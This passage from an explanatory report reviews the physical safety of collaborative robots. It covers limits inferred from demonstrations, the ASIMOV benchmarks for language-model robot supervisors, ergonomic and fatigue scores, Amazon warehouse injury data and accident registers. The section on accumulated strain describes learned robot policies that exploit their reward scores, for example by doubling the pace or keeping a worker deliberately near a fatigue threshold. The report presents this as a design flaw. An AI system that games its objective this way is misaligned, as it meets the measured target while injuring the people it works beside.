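The reasoning is that a perfect demonstrator would have taken the better option if it had been allowed. Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove this for demonstrators who always find the best permitted path, and acknowledge that real ones may not. If a person hands over a screw in 1.2 seconds and the model finds a way to do it in 0.8, the method classifies the faster way as breaking a rule, even though the person may not have thought of it.

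In five simulated tasks, the method reduced constraint violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with the main earlier method that learns from fixed recordings. In the best case, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 time steps. However, the constraints applied to walking and running robots, and none limited contact with a person.

A simpler test in the same paper shows that the direction of an error matters. The hidden limit was a wall at −3.0, and the robot had to stay on the higher side of it. From a single demonstration, a version of the method that was given the general form of the limit placed the wall at −2.05, which would keep the robot further away than necessary. The earlier method placed it at −3.99, which would let the robot drive into the wall. If the limit were on force, an error in the second direction could hurt someone, while one in the first only wastes time.

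### Limits that leave no trace

A demonstration is evidence for a rule only if people would otherwise have been tempted to break it. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, agents crossed a grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and a hidden rule forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm didn't find this rule from 100 demonstrations, because agents heading right would rarely make that move anyway.

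The formula gives the same result for the handover. If the forbidden path is worth 2 points and the best one 10, people take the forbidden path only about 0.03% of the time even when no rule exists. Ten recordings in which nobody takes it are therefore only 0.3% more likely if the rule exists than if it doesn't. A person who hands over a screw gains nothing by squeezing a colleague's fingers against the bench, so recordings of handovers provide almost no evidence about whether a rule forbids it. But a robot with stronger motors and a reward for every fraction of a second saved might gain by doing so.

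Habit causes the opposite mistake. Suppose one person in 20 always takes the detour out of habit. Ten detours by the same person are then only about 20 times as likely with a rule as without one, instead of more than a billion times. If ten different people each take the detour once, the ratio is still over 70 million. Recording many people a few times is therefore better than recording a few people many times, but it doesn't help if everyone learned the same habit from one trainer.

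People also tend to keep well clear of a limit. In methods based on optimisation, including Zhang, Chou and Chiu's, every limit has a multiplier λ, which measures how much reward the demonstrator gives up because of it. At the best permitted path,

λ · c = 0

where c is zero at the limit and negative inside it. If a demonstrator stays inside the limit, c is negative and λ must be zero, so the limit had no effect on the path and the path can't reveal where it is. Scobee and Sastry's rule instead favours constraints that forbid as much as possible without excluding a demonstration, so it can mistake the edge of people's usual behaviour for the limit. If everyone presses a palm with 3 newtons or less, the inferred limit could end up near 3 newtons, although most of Fraunhofer's volunteers felt pain only at much higher forces. The robot would be gentle but needlessly slow.

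Careless demonstrations are more dangerous. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm requires every demonstration to respect the constraint, and it may learn a looser constraint if any demonstration doesn't. If people press too hard in 1% of handovers, a set of 100 recordings has a 63% chance of including at least one that is too hard. Someone would have to find and remove those recordings before training, which is difficult if the limit is unknown.

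### Stops, complaints and preferences

A person who stops a robot or pushes it away is reacting to what the robot just did, so the reaction can locate a limit that demonstrators never approach. In Fraunhofer's pain experiments, volunteers gave this kind of feedback under controlled conditions by signalling when contact began to hurt.

The main benefit of a personal limit is speed. Fraunhofer's thresholds for clamping a palm with the small metal block ranged from 9.2 to 200.6 newtons, with a median of 43.3. A robot that must not hurt anyone in that group has to stay below 9.2 newtons. With a worker at the median, a personal limit would allow nearly five times as much force and, in the two-mass model of a collision, nearly five times the speed.

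How the robot searches for the limit determines how often it hurts the worker. The quickest search tests the middle of the remaining range each time and halves the range according to whether the contact hurt. If the range is halved by ratio, four contacts would narrow it to a width of about 20%, but the first would be at 43 newtons, which hurts about half of people. A gentler search starts at 9.2 newtons and raises the force by 20% each time. A worker with the median threshold would feel no pain until the tenth contact, which exceeds the threshold by about a tenth. The robot should then lower the limit to a force that didn't hurt, with some margin, and leave a wider margin at the back of the hand, where repeated measurements agreed poorly.

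A blow is over before the worker can stop the robot, so the worker can only report pain afterwards. The robot therefore has to increase its speed in small steps.

The absence of a complaint is weaker evidence than a complaint. Some participants in the palm-reaching trial moved their hands to help the gripper finish the pickup. An algorithm that learned only from stops would have counted all those handovers as acceptable, although the participants had done part of the robot's work. A worker who is behind on a quota may also put up with pain that a laboratory volunteer would not. And someone who pushes the arm away may do so because it is blocking their view.

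Pooled ratings have a similar weakness. The median comfort score in the first dressing study was 6 out of 7, but a median can be that high even if nearly half the ratings are low. Both dressing studies and the palm-reaching trial used one force limit for everybody, and none tested whether fitting the limit to each person would have made the task more comfortable or faster.

Researchers can also ask people to choose between two movements. The maximum-entropy formula predicts how often a person will choose each one, so an algorithm can infer from the choices how much the person values speed and gentleness. Suppose a worker usually prefers a quick handover at 8 newtons to a slow one at 4. This shows how the worker trades force against time, but not the force at which contact starts to hurt. It makes sense to use preferences to adjust the reward, and to base limits on stops and reports of pain.

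A personal limit is safe only for the person who supplied it. If a more sensitive colleague takes over the workstation, the robot has to detect the change and return to the cautious starting value.

### Injury reports as a test of common sense

Large language models have learned from a great deal of text about how people get hurt. Google DeepMind tests this knowledge with the ASIMOV series of benchmarks. The first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, draws on a US database of injuries treated in the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. The database grows by roughly 500,000 cases a year, each with a short account of what happened. To make some questions harder, the researchers had a language model add a detail that reverses the right answer.

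*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* introduces the second version of a safety benchmark. In one scenario, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could alert her. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity, and say how alerting the grandmother would change the risk. Five people answered the same questions for each scenario, and the researchers dropped questions on which people disagreed too much. Another part of the benchmark gives the model a picture and a rule, such as the maximum weight the robot can lift, and asks it to point to objects that the rule allows.

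These were the results for leading models in September 2025:

| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct, average of three large models |
| Recognise a severe risk | The same scenarios | 88.7% correct, average of the same models |
| Judge whether an action is safe | The same scenarios | 74% correct, best model |
| Judge the severity of injury after the action | The same scenarios | 66% correct, best model |
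| Point only to permitted objects | 164 pictures with rules | Rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models did worse as the questions moved from describing a danger to acting on it. They were also worse at recognising risks in videos than in text. Training can reduce the gap. After extra training on just 200 pictures with rules, a Gemini model for robots broke the rules less often than any of the major models.

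*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's robot models recognised injury risks better than the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6% in text and 10% in video. The company released a successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

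The company introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with that release. It tests a model that supervises a robot by giving tasks to a separate policy, which moves the robot's arms and legs. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the supervising model has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when someone comes too close, withhold tasks that the policy is unlikely to complete, and ask a person for help when an instruction is unclear.

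### From recognising a danger to moving gently

None of these scores measures how hard a robot presses on anyone. The rules in the second ASIMOV benchmark mostly concern the robot's equipment and the objects it handles, such as payload, gripper shape and temperature. A model could correctly answer that a fast-moving gripper may bruise a hand, and the policy controlling the gripper could still move it at full speed.

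Refusal is one way for knowledge to affect behaviour. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent language models control of a robot and four unsafe instructions. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. Refusal is useful against a harmful command, but it doesn't stop a robot from carrying out a harmless one, such as "hand me the screw", too roughly.

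A robot can also stop. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the supervising model can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Hansen and Xu describe a humanoid that halted when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. Stopping could prevent contact if the model reacts in time. In the 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds when judging the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time. Hansen and Xu give an average error of 0.96 seconds for the newer model in a more general test of finding when something happens in a video. These figures are errors in timing recorded events, not reaction times, but they are large compared with the tenth of a second that a conventional monitoring system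 might need.

When a task requires contact, the model's knowledge has to change a numerical setting in the controller. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe how a system can translate a spoken or written rule, such as a maximum of 5 newtons on a cable, into a formal force limit that a safety filter enforces. A worker could then ask the robot to be gentler with a sore hand. A model that detects the hand resting on the bench could also select the much lower speed limit for clamping, since the robot could trap the hand against the bench.

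Used this way, a model's ability to recognise danger could make a robot gentler. However, the filter would be what makes the robot gentler, and the benefit would depend on the model supplying the right number. A fair test would measure contact force with and without the model's output. The ASIMOV benchmarks don't include such a test.

### Whether an inferred limit can count as a safeguard

Safety engineers can reasonably object that nobody can certify an inferred limit. A limit inferred from recordings depends on who was recorded and on assumptions about why they behaved as they did, and neither has a known failure rate. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that its own models' stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't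 certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

The usual engineering answer is to put the inferred limit underneath a fixed one:

permitted force = the smaller of (fixed limit, inferred limit)

Suppose the fixed limit is 140 newtons and the robot has inferred a limit of 35 for the worker beside it. If the robot wrongly infers 500, it still can't exceed 140, and if it wrongly infers 2, it becomes slow. An inspector needs to certify only the fixed limit and the circuit that enforces it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar division, in which a model reasons about safety in words and separate low-level systems handle tasks such as avoiding collisions.

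This answer is convincing for force and fits the evidence on pain. Contact at the standard's fixed limits already hurts most people, so the inferred limit would provide comfort while the certified one guarded against injury. If the inference failed, the person could feel pain but would still have the certified limit's protection against injury.

A robot that may only tighten the fixed limit also can't act on some of the most useful things it could infer, those that would justify a looser limit. For example, if the fixed limit has to assume clamping, the robot can't speed up when it infers that a hand is free to move and not resting on a bench. Thumm and colleagues' shield does gain speed by distinguishing free contact from clamping, but it relies on measured positions and a map of the surroundings instead of a language model's judgement.

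Reducing a robot's force or speed isn't always safer. An arm that suddenly loosens its grip may drop a heavy part on someone's foot, and a humanoid that stops in mid-step may fall. The designer has to decide for each quantity whether raising or lowering it is safer, and may need to set a minimum as well as a maximum.

The answer fails for rules with no fixed numerical limit. No standard sets a permitted amount of peanut for a person with an allergy, or a force at which a robot may drag a screw point-down across a palm. If the model misses such a danger, the force limit may still allow the movement. A designer can handle some of these cases with ordinary engineering, such as a gripper that always covers the point of the screw. For the rest, the robot depends on a judgement that nobody can yet certify, which is a reason to keep it away from tasks where a single mistake could cause serious harm.

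## Studies of posture, fatigue and strain over a working day

A robot can stay within every contact limit and still wear out a worker's shoulder. A robot arm that collects screws from a worker's palm determines how far and how often the worker reaches, but a force sensor measures neither. Ergonomists have measured this kind of load for decades, mostly with methods designed for an observer taking notes by hand.

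### Scores for posture and lifting

Rapid Upper Limb Assessment (RULA) and Rapid Entire Body Assessment (REBA) turn a posture into one number. An observer estimates the angles of the neck, trunk, legs, arms and wrists, gives points for each, and combines the points using tables. In *Ergonomic Optimization in Worker-Robot Bimanual Object Handover*, Amani and Akhavian (2024) give the ranges as 1 to 7 for RULA and 1 to 15 for REBA, with higher scores meaning more risk.

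REBA's scoring tables are coarse. They combine a score for the neck, trunk and legs with another for the arms and wrists. When the first score is 8, arm and wrist posture can worsen from a score of 6 to 10 without changing the final result. REBA also takes little account of pace. It adds one point for an action repeated more than four times a minute, whether the rate is five or fifty.

Kee (2022), in *Systematic Comparison of OWAS, RULA, and REBA Based on a Literature Review*, found that RULA's risk levels matched discomfort and musculoskeletal disorders more closely than those of REBA or OWAS, an older method from the steel industry. Kee's *Comparison of LEBA and RULA Based on Postural Load Criteria* (2022) found that a newer score, LEBA, did better than RULA. These associations across groups of workers don't give the risk for one person or show that a robot that lowers the score prevents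 injuries. *Comparing risk assessment methods for work-related musculoskeletal disorders* compares REBA and OWAS with loads measured inside the body, and lists validity among the main weaknesses of such methods.

For lifting, the US institute NIOSH has an equation that gives a weight limit instead of a score. *Automation of Workplace Lifting Hazard Assessment for Musculoskeletal Injury Prevention* writes it in metric units:

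recommended weight = 23 kg × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM

The result is the load that nearly all healthy workers could lift over a substantial period without a higher risk of low back pain. The multipliers cover horizontal reach (HM), height (VM), vertical travel (DM), twisting (AM), frequency (FM) and grip (CM). Each is 1 under ideal conditions and smaller otherwise. The horizontal multiplier is 25/H, where H is the horizontal distance in centimetres from the ankles to the hands.

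If a robot presents a box at a reach of 25 centimetres and everything else is ideal, the recommended weight limit is 23 kilograms. At a reach of 50 centimetres, the limit halves to 11.5 kilograms. The height multiplier is 1 − 0.003 × |V − 75|, where V is the height of the hands in centimetres, so also presenting the box at a height of 150 centimetres reduces the limit to 8.9 kilograms. If the worker also has to twist by 45 degrees, the twisting multiplier, 1 − 0.0032 × 45, reduces it to 7.6 kilograms.

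The lifting index is the actual weight divided by the recommended weight. A 10-kilogram box has an index of 0.43 in the first position and 1.3 in the last. An index above 1 means the weight exceeds the recommendation, and *Assessing low-back loading during lifting using personalized electromyography-driven trunk models* links values above 3 to a high risk of injury. The robot's pace affects the index through the frequency multiplier, which shrinks as lifts per minute increase.

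The equation's results look more precise than the evidence behind it justifies. Garg, Hegmann and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective cohort study of low back pain*, set out to follow workers over time because few such studies had measured the physical demands of the job. A one-time survey can make heavy jobs look safer than they are, because people whose backs hurt tend to leave them. The equation also covers only lifting and the lower back, so it doesn't help assess the strain of driving a screw, where the load is the worker's own raised arm.

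### Fatigue and stress

A fatigue model adds time. In a simple version, fatigue F runs from 0 (rested) to 1 (exhausted), and after t minutes it is

working: F = 1 − (1 − F₀)·e^(−λt)  resting: F = F₀·e^(−μt)

where F₀ is the fatigue at the start, and λ and μ are rates that depend on the person and the task. Take λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.05 per minute. An hour's work brings a rested worker to 0.70, a ten-minute break reduces that to 0.42, and a second hour brings it to 0.83. The worker ends the second hour more tired than the first, although the robot behaved identically in both.

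Researchers estimate fatigue from muscle signals, energy use or people's own reports. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026) uses people's own reports to model mental and physical strain in construction work with robots. Fatigue models can predict when a muscle weakens or a person feels worn out, but they do not estimate how many weeks of such fatigue cause lasting damage.

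Stress near a moving robot is harder to observe. In *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023) infer it from how long a person takes to start moving after the robot does, and from whether their head points towards the object. They based this on an earlier study in which people gave better ratings to robots they watched closely and moved in time with. Both signs are ambiguous, because someone may also watch a robot closely out of fear. The researchers divide the reaction time by the duration of the robot's movement, so a slower robot appears less stressful even if the person reacts no sooner. A delay of 0.6 seconds counts as 0.3 if the robot takes two seconds and 0.2 if it takes three. The supporting evidence concerns people's opinions of the robot and doesn't show that these signs predict injury.

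### Why accumulated strain is hard to learn

The palm-reaching policy can receive the same input at the first handover of a shift and at the 400th. It can't slow down for a tired worker because nothing in its input distinguishes that worker from a rested one.

A policy can account for a person's fatigue if its observations include an estimate of it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) takes this approach outside robotics, for an algorithm that decides whether a person or an AI should handle each case. It adds a running count of the cases the person has handled and uses a Lagrangian method to keep the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper bound. The count never falls, even after a lunch break, so a robot that works beside someone all day would also need a model of recovery.

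Delay causes a second problem. If the robot makes one decision per handover, 400 times a shift, with the discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, then at the first handover, soreness at the end of the shift counts for less than 2% of its full weight. A designer can remove the discount and set a limit for the whole shift, but an injury may take months or years to appear. By then the factory may have retrained the policy several times and the worker may have changed jobs. No practical training run includes that outcome, so the designer has to use a score instead.

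The robot then learns to optimise what the score measures and can ignore what it leaves out. If the score rewards good posture and high output, the robot can move the handover to a comfortable height and double the pace. Fatigue scores can also have bad effects. In *A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017), the robot is penalised when a rested person is idle or a tired one is busy, and rewarded when the person is at the medium level of fatigue. A robot that optimised this score perfectly would try to keep its partner moderately tired all day.

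*Synergy Over Spiral* (2025) models people and robots filling warehouse orders. The robot is penalised only when the worker's fatigue passes a threshold. Below that threshold, its reward depends only on productivity, which gives it an incentive to keep the worker's fatigue just under the threshold. The model also assumes that workers choose between normal and high effort by weighing reward against fatigue, but a worker on a quota may not have that choice.

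### Robots that adjust the handover

Stepped scores are hard for an algorithm to optimise because most small movements leave them unchanged, which gives it no direction to follow. One solution is to smooth the score. *Ergonomically Intelligent Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) trained a neural network to reproduce RULA with 99.73% accuracy in a form that a robot can optimise. This figure measures agreement with RULA, so the network also reproduces any errors in RULA's assessment of injury risk.

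Amani and Akhavian used reinforcement learning to find the best place for a simulated robot to hand a box to an animated construction worker. The robot could choose from about 3.4 million positions, spaced 3 millimetres apart. Most positions scored 6 or 7 on a posture score taken from REBA's intermediate steps, and only about 140 (0.004%) reached the best score of 4. The algorithm found that score within two minutes, whereas checking every position took about three hours. The animated worker can be resized to match a particular person, but it never tires, and no real person took part in the study.

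Lagomarsino and colleagues tested their learning algorithm with twelve people, who took a mug from a robot to make coffee. After each handover, the robot updated its estimate of how well a combination of object angle, distance and speed worked for that person. Its reward was the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for mental comfort, posture and the robot's energy use. The learned settings matched most participants' preferences and improved their comfort and their trust in the robot.

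Averaging lets energy savings offset a worse posture point for point. The researchers included energy because extreme efforts to please the person can produce long, odd movements that unsettle people. They scored posture by its worst moment and left out accumulated load because the interaction was quick. Their algorithm, a multi-armed bandit, also has no changing state, so it can't represent a worker who is more tired at the 400th mug than at the first.

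A handover point can be close to a person's hand and still be awkward to reach. *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* (2025) compared a robot that plans around a person's restricted joints with one that minimises how far the hand has to travel. In a test with seated participants and a simulated wrist restriction, the distance-minimising robot chose a point about as far away but higher up. This made people bend their elbows and shoulders significantly further, especially tall people with long arms. Participants reported that the robot that planned around their joints let them adopt a more comfortable posture (p = 0.01), with fewer compensating movements (p = 0.02) and more confidence (p = 0.03). They repeated each condition three times, which is enough to compare postures but far too few to reveal strain.

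Reducing effort is not always the right goal, because a care robot should encourage someone to use a shoulder that a factory might want to spare. *GRACE* (2025) predicts how far a person with limited mobility can reach and places objects such as a water bottle accordingly. In a trial with a real robot, this improved users' sense of control and their ratings of safety and physical effort, and encouraged them to take a more active part.

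Other robots respond to fatigue as it develops. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reviews a system that tracks a worker's movements and estimates energy use. When fatigue passes a safe limit, the robot takes over some tasks and returns them once the worker has recovered. Another robot follows the person's lead at first and takes on more of the effort as electrical signals from the shoulder muscles show fatigue. For robots working with several people, *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) distinguishes between minimising the team's total fatigue and minimising one person's. Minimising the total could be unfair, because most of the work could go to whoever tires slowest.

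The heights at which a humanoid can share a load depend on the proportions of its legs, trunk and arms, whatever policy it learns, so a designer can rule out some bad postures before training begins. *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots* (2026) calculated the stress on the lower back for eight body models of different sex, height and weight, each holding a load at various heights. Nobody had recorded the strain that an earlier robot put on people, so the researchers could not compare against it directly.

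Amazon already adjusts working height on a large scale. It reports that its software directs warehouse employees to pick and store products between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has reduced cumulative force by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder. If cumulative force grows in proportion to the number of items, handling about 5% more items in a shift would cancel the benefit for the back.

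### Pace and injury in warehouses

Amazon has more than a million robots, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Most carry shelves to people who stand at stations and pick out products, and they rarely touch anyone. The evidence on how this work affects people concerns the whole system of software, targets and robots, not policies trained by reinforcement learning. But it is the best available record of what happens when robots remove the walking from a job and the pace rises.

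*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) linked warehouse robots to 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, and attributed the increase at least partly to the pace of work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that severe injuries, such as broken bones, caused people to miss work, while non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive-motion problems, often led to lighter duties. Non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as Prime Day. In online posts, workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting but more repetitive, with pick rates in some cases two to three times as high.

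Other comparisons seem to contradict each other:

| Reported by | Period | Injuries at Amazon's robotic sites compared with its other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Engadget, from an investigation by the newsroom Reveal | 2016–2019 | Serious injuries 50% higher |
| OnLabor, from a union coalition's report | 2019 | Serious injuries more than 54% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | Recordable and lost-time injuries lower |

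Different definitions of a serious injury may explain part of the conflict. If a traditional warehouse has 50 severe and 50 non-severe injuries a year, applying Burtch and colleagues' percentages gives 30 severe and about 89 non-severe, a 19% rise in the total. The total rises whenever non-severe injuries were more than about a third of the original number. A "serious" category that includes people moved to light duty could therefore rise even as lost-time injuries fall. Employers also influence the split, because offering light duty to someone with a bad back moves the injury from the lost-time category to a less severe one.

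The most specific figures on pace come from Project Elderwand, an internal Amazon study of picking at robotic stations. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, describes the study. To protect the lower back, the study proposed a maximum of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Workers averaged 2,398 picks, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

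The benefit of the limit is less clear than the report suggests. Elderwand estimated a 19.1% reduction in the risk of musculoskeletal disorders. Picks would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the estimate seems to assume that risk is proportional to picks. But the study also found that risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every extra 100 items, which would make the reduction only about 3% to 4%.

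Elderwand proposed software that would stop assigning work to anyone who was over the limit. Amazon tried it on a small scale and says it was ineffective. According to testimony that the committee quotes, the software could not enforce the limit, and the trial was also too small to measure an effect on injuries. The trial therefore did not show whether fewer repetitions would protect workers. For a robot that sets the pace itself, a cap on handovers per shift would be easier to enforce, since a simple counter outside the policy could do it.

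A second internal study, Project Soteria, linked speed to injury and proposed slowing the work at robotic sites. Another Amazon team disputed this, finding that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. But injury also slows people down. One worker the committee interviewed had managed 212 picks an hour before he hurt his shoulder and 55 afterwards. The second team acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time and had no data on the rates that managers expected. The committee never received the data behind either analysis, so neither settles whether faster work causes more injuries.

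Amazon argues more broadly that its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its lost-time rate by 75%, while deliveries got faster. In the company's latest worldwide figures, reported in InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), the two rates have fallen by 43% and 70% since 2019. These are large improvements, but delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast each person works. Amazon says it delivers faster because it stores products closer to customers and has cut steps, not because it pushes people harder.

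The dispute has also been litigated in Washington State, whose regulator cited Amazon over repetitive movements and a fast pace at three sites. In July 2024 a judge found too little evidence that the pace was hazardous, according to Amazon's account in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Says Washington State Injury Case Has Been Dismissed* (2024). Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* reports that the company also won the next stage and that the regulator planned to appeal to the superior court. The regulator failed to prove its case about those sites, but the rulings don't establish that the pace was safe.

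## Injuries in real workplaces: accident registers and individual cases

The warehouse figures mostly concern strain that builds up over weeks. Accident registers also record sudden injuries, from cut hands to deaths, so they can show whether the limits laboratories and committees have worked on match the ways robots hurt people.

### Four sets of records

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles a census of fatal work injuries from death certificates, inspectors' reports, news stories and other documents. The census had no separate code for robots. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) therefore searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", read the matches, and found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years.

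*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examines nonfatal injuries using reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Employers must tell OSHA when a work accident causes an inpatient hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) uses South Korean cases from government statistics and investigation reports. The largest set of cases comes from Ohio's public insurer for work injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues screened 2,399 claims containing keywords that suggested a robot, and judged that 1,076 involved one (*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, 2026).

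| Records | Cases | Type of robot | Main injuries or body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 stationary, 7 mobile | 25 people caught or crushed |
| US severe injuries, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents with 93 injuries | 54 stationary, 23 mobile | Stationary: finger amputations, fractures of head and torso. Mobile: fractures of legs and feet |
| South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 | Industrial robots | Hands and fingers 31%, head and face 24%, neck, shoulder and chest 22% |
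| Ohio claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 fixed, 64 mobile, 75 unclear | Open wounds in 30% of claims, bruises in 28% |

Crushing is the most common way for a robot to kill someone. Of the 41 deaths, 25 were coded as being caught or compressed and only 5 as being struck by an object, although Layne writes of robots "striking" workers. In South Korea, 191 of the 369 accidents (52%) involved someone being caught or crushed, and 134 (36%) were collisions. This fits the DLR simulations, in which a heavy robot did far more damage to a clamped chest or head than it could do to a head that was free to move.

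Of the Ohio claims, 85% were for medical care alone or for a week or less off work. Open wounds were slightly more common than bruises, and tables of blunt-force limits offer little protection against cuts. The experiments on pigs' feet are closer to cuts than the pain studies are, but the trials of learned policies measured force and not whether a tool could cut.

Where accident records describe the work under way, it is often maintenance. Maintenance appears in the records of 24 of the 41 US deaths. Seventeen of those 24 records specify the job, and in 12 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In South Korea, 43% of accidents happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but Lee and colleagues explain that these involved abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without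 properly stopping the robot. Layne notes that OSHA cites studies from Japan and Sweden in which many injuries also occurred during repair, testing, setup and programming.

Maintenance featured in 42% of the US descriptions up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. The later descriptions were fuller in general (the share that named the type of robot rose from 53% to 91%), so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that maintenance became more dangerous.

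### How many robots were collaborative, or learned

Suresh and colleagues classify 815 of the Ohio claims, or 76%, as collaborative, but this category probably includes many people who loaded or tended conventional robots. Robots that share space with people may therefore not be the main source of robot injuries, as the figure suggests. The reviewers worked from descriptions of one to three sentences, and they counted tasks such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding as collaborative applications. Welders and workers in related trades were the largest occupational group among the claimants. Manufacturing also produced 68 robot claims in 2001, when few factories had an arm designed to work in the open.

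Nobody can calculate from these records what share of injuries comes from collaborative applications. Layne writes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, but doesn't count the exceptions. The analysis of OSHA reports separates stationary robots from mobile ones, but a stationary arm can stand inside a cage or beside a worker.

It is even harder to establish whether the robot had a learned controller. Suresh and colleagues coded whether each robot was mobile, collaborative, caged and powered, but not what kind of software controlled it. Layne coded the type of robot, its mobility and any maintenance, but not the controller either. The study periods also end too early, with the most recent OSHA reports in the analysis dating from 2022, three years before AgiBot's production-line pilot. A few earlier robots may have used learned software, but the registers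 don't identify them.

The lack of standard codes makes it hard to establish how often robots injure people, according to NIOSH (quoted in Claims Journal, 2019). NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes how investigators in Washington State looked for cases by searching injury records for keywords and asking field inspectors. Better codes would solve part of this problem, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering one for robots when Layne wrote in 2023.

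Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. This would not be enough for a robot with a learned policy, because retraining changes how the robot moves but not its model number. An investigator would also need the policy version, the settings of any safety filter and a recording of the robot's sensor readings and commands in the seconds before contact.

### Missing hours and missing injuries

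Estimating risk from a count of injuries requires dividing it by the amount of exposure. The US deaths numbered 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot may therefore have fallen a great deal. Deaths per hour of work close to a robot could have risen or fallen, because most of those robots stood behind fences and nobody recorded how long people spent inside the fences.

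Ohio's claims have the same weakness. Annual claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have helped. They could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. Fewer factory jobs, or more employers insuring themselves, would also have reduced the number of claims. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 to 23, but the final year was 2020, when the pandemic closed factories.

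The lack of exposure data matters especially for a new technology with few or no recorded injuries. If robots with learned policies had worked beside people for a million hours without a severe injury, we could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 per million hours, or roughly one injury a year for every 170 full-time workers. If they had worked only 10,000 hours without a severe injury, that upper limit would be 100 times higher. When a register lists no injuries from these robots and doesn't record their hours, readers can't tell which limit applies.

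Registers also miss injuries, especially minor ones. If a robot arm squeezes a worker's palm hard enough to hurt, but not to need treatment, the injury won't appear in any of the four sets of records. Even the records of more serious injuries are incomplete. Ohio recorded 159 robot claims with at least eight days off work in 20 years, or about 8 a year. The OSHA reports yielded fewer than 10 accidents a year from a much larger area, although they leave out the states that run their own safety agencies. The two sources define injuries differently, since a bad back can keep someone off work without a hospital stay. Comparing them therefore shows how much the apparent size of the problem depends on which injuries a register counts, but not how many cases are missing.

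The Ohio insurer doesn't cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Yet 29 of the 41 US deaths happened at sites with more than 100 workers, and car plants are among the heaviest users of robots. Suresh and colleagues also note that some workers don't claim because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. Temporary workers may be especially exposed. Temp agencies accounted for 114 of the 158 service-sector claims, and 98 of those claimants were working in manufacturing.

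### When the worker gets the blame

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. They conclude that risk assessments should give more attention to operators' psychology and other personal factors, which none of the three assessments they examined had evaluated.

Those assessments also suggest a more physical explanation. In one, an operator loaded and unloaded camera modules less than two metres from a robot with no barrier between them. The company identified 27 hazards, 21 of them mechanical, and the operator wore a helmet, goggles and earplugs. None of this equipment protects the hands, which robots injured more often than any other body part in the Korean data.

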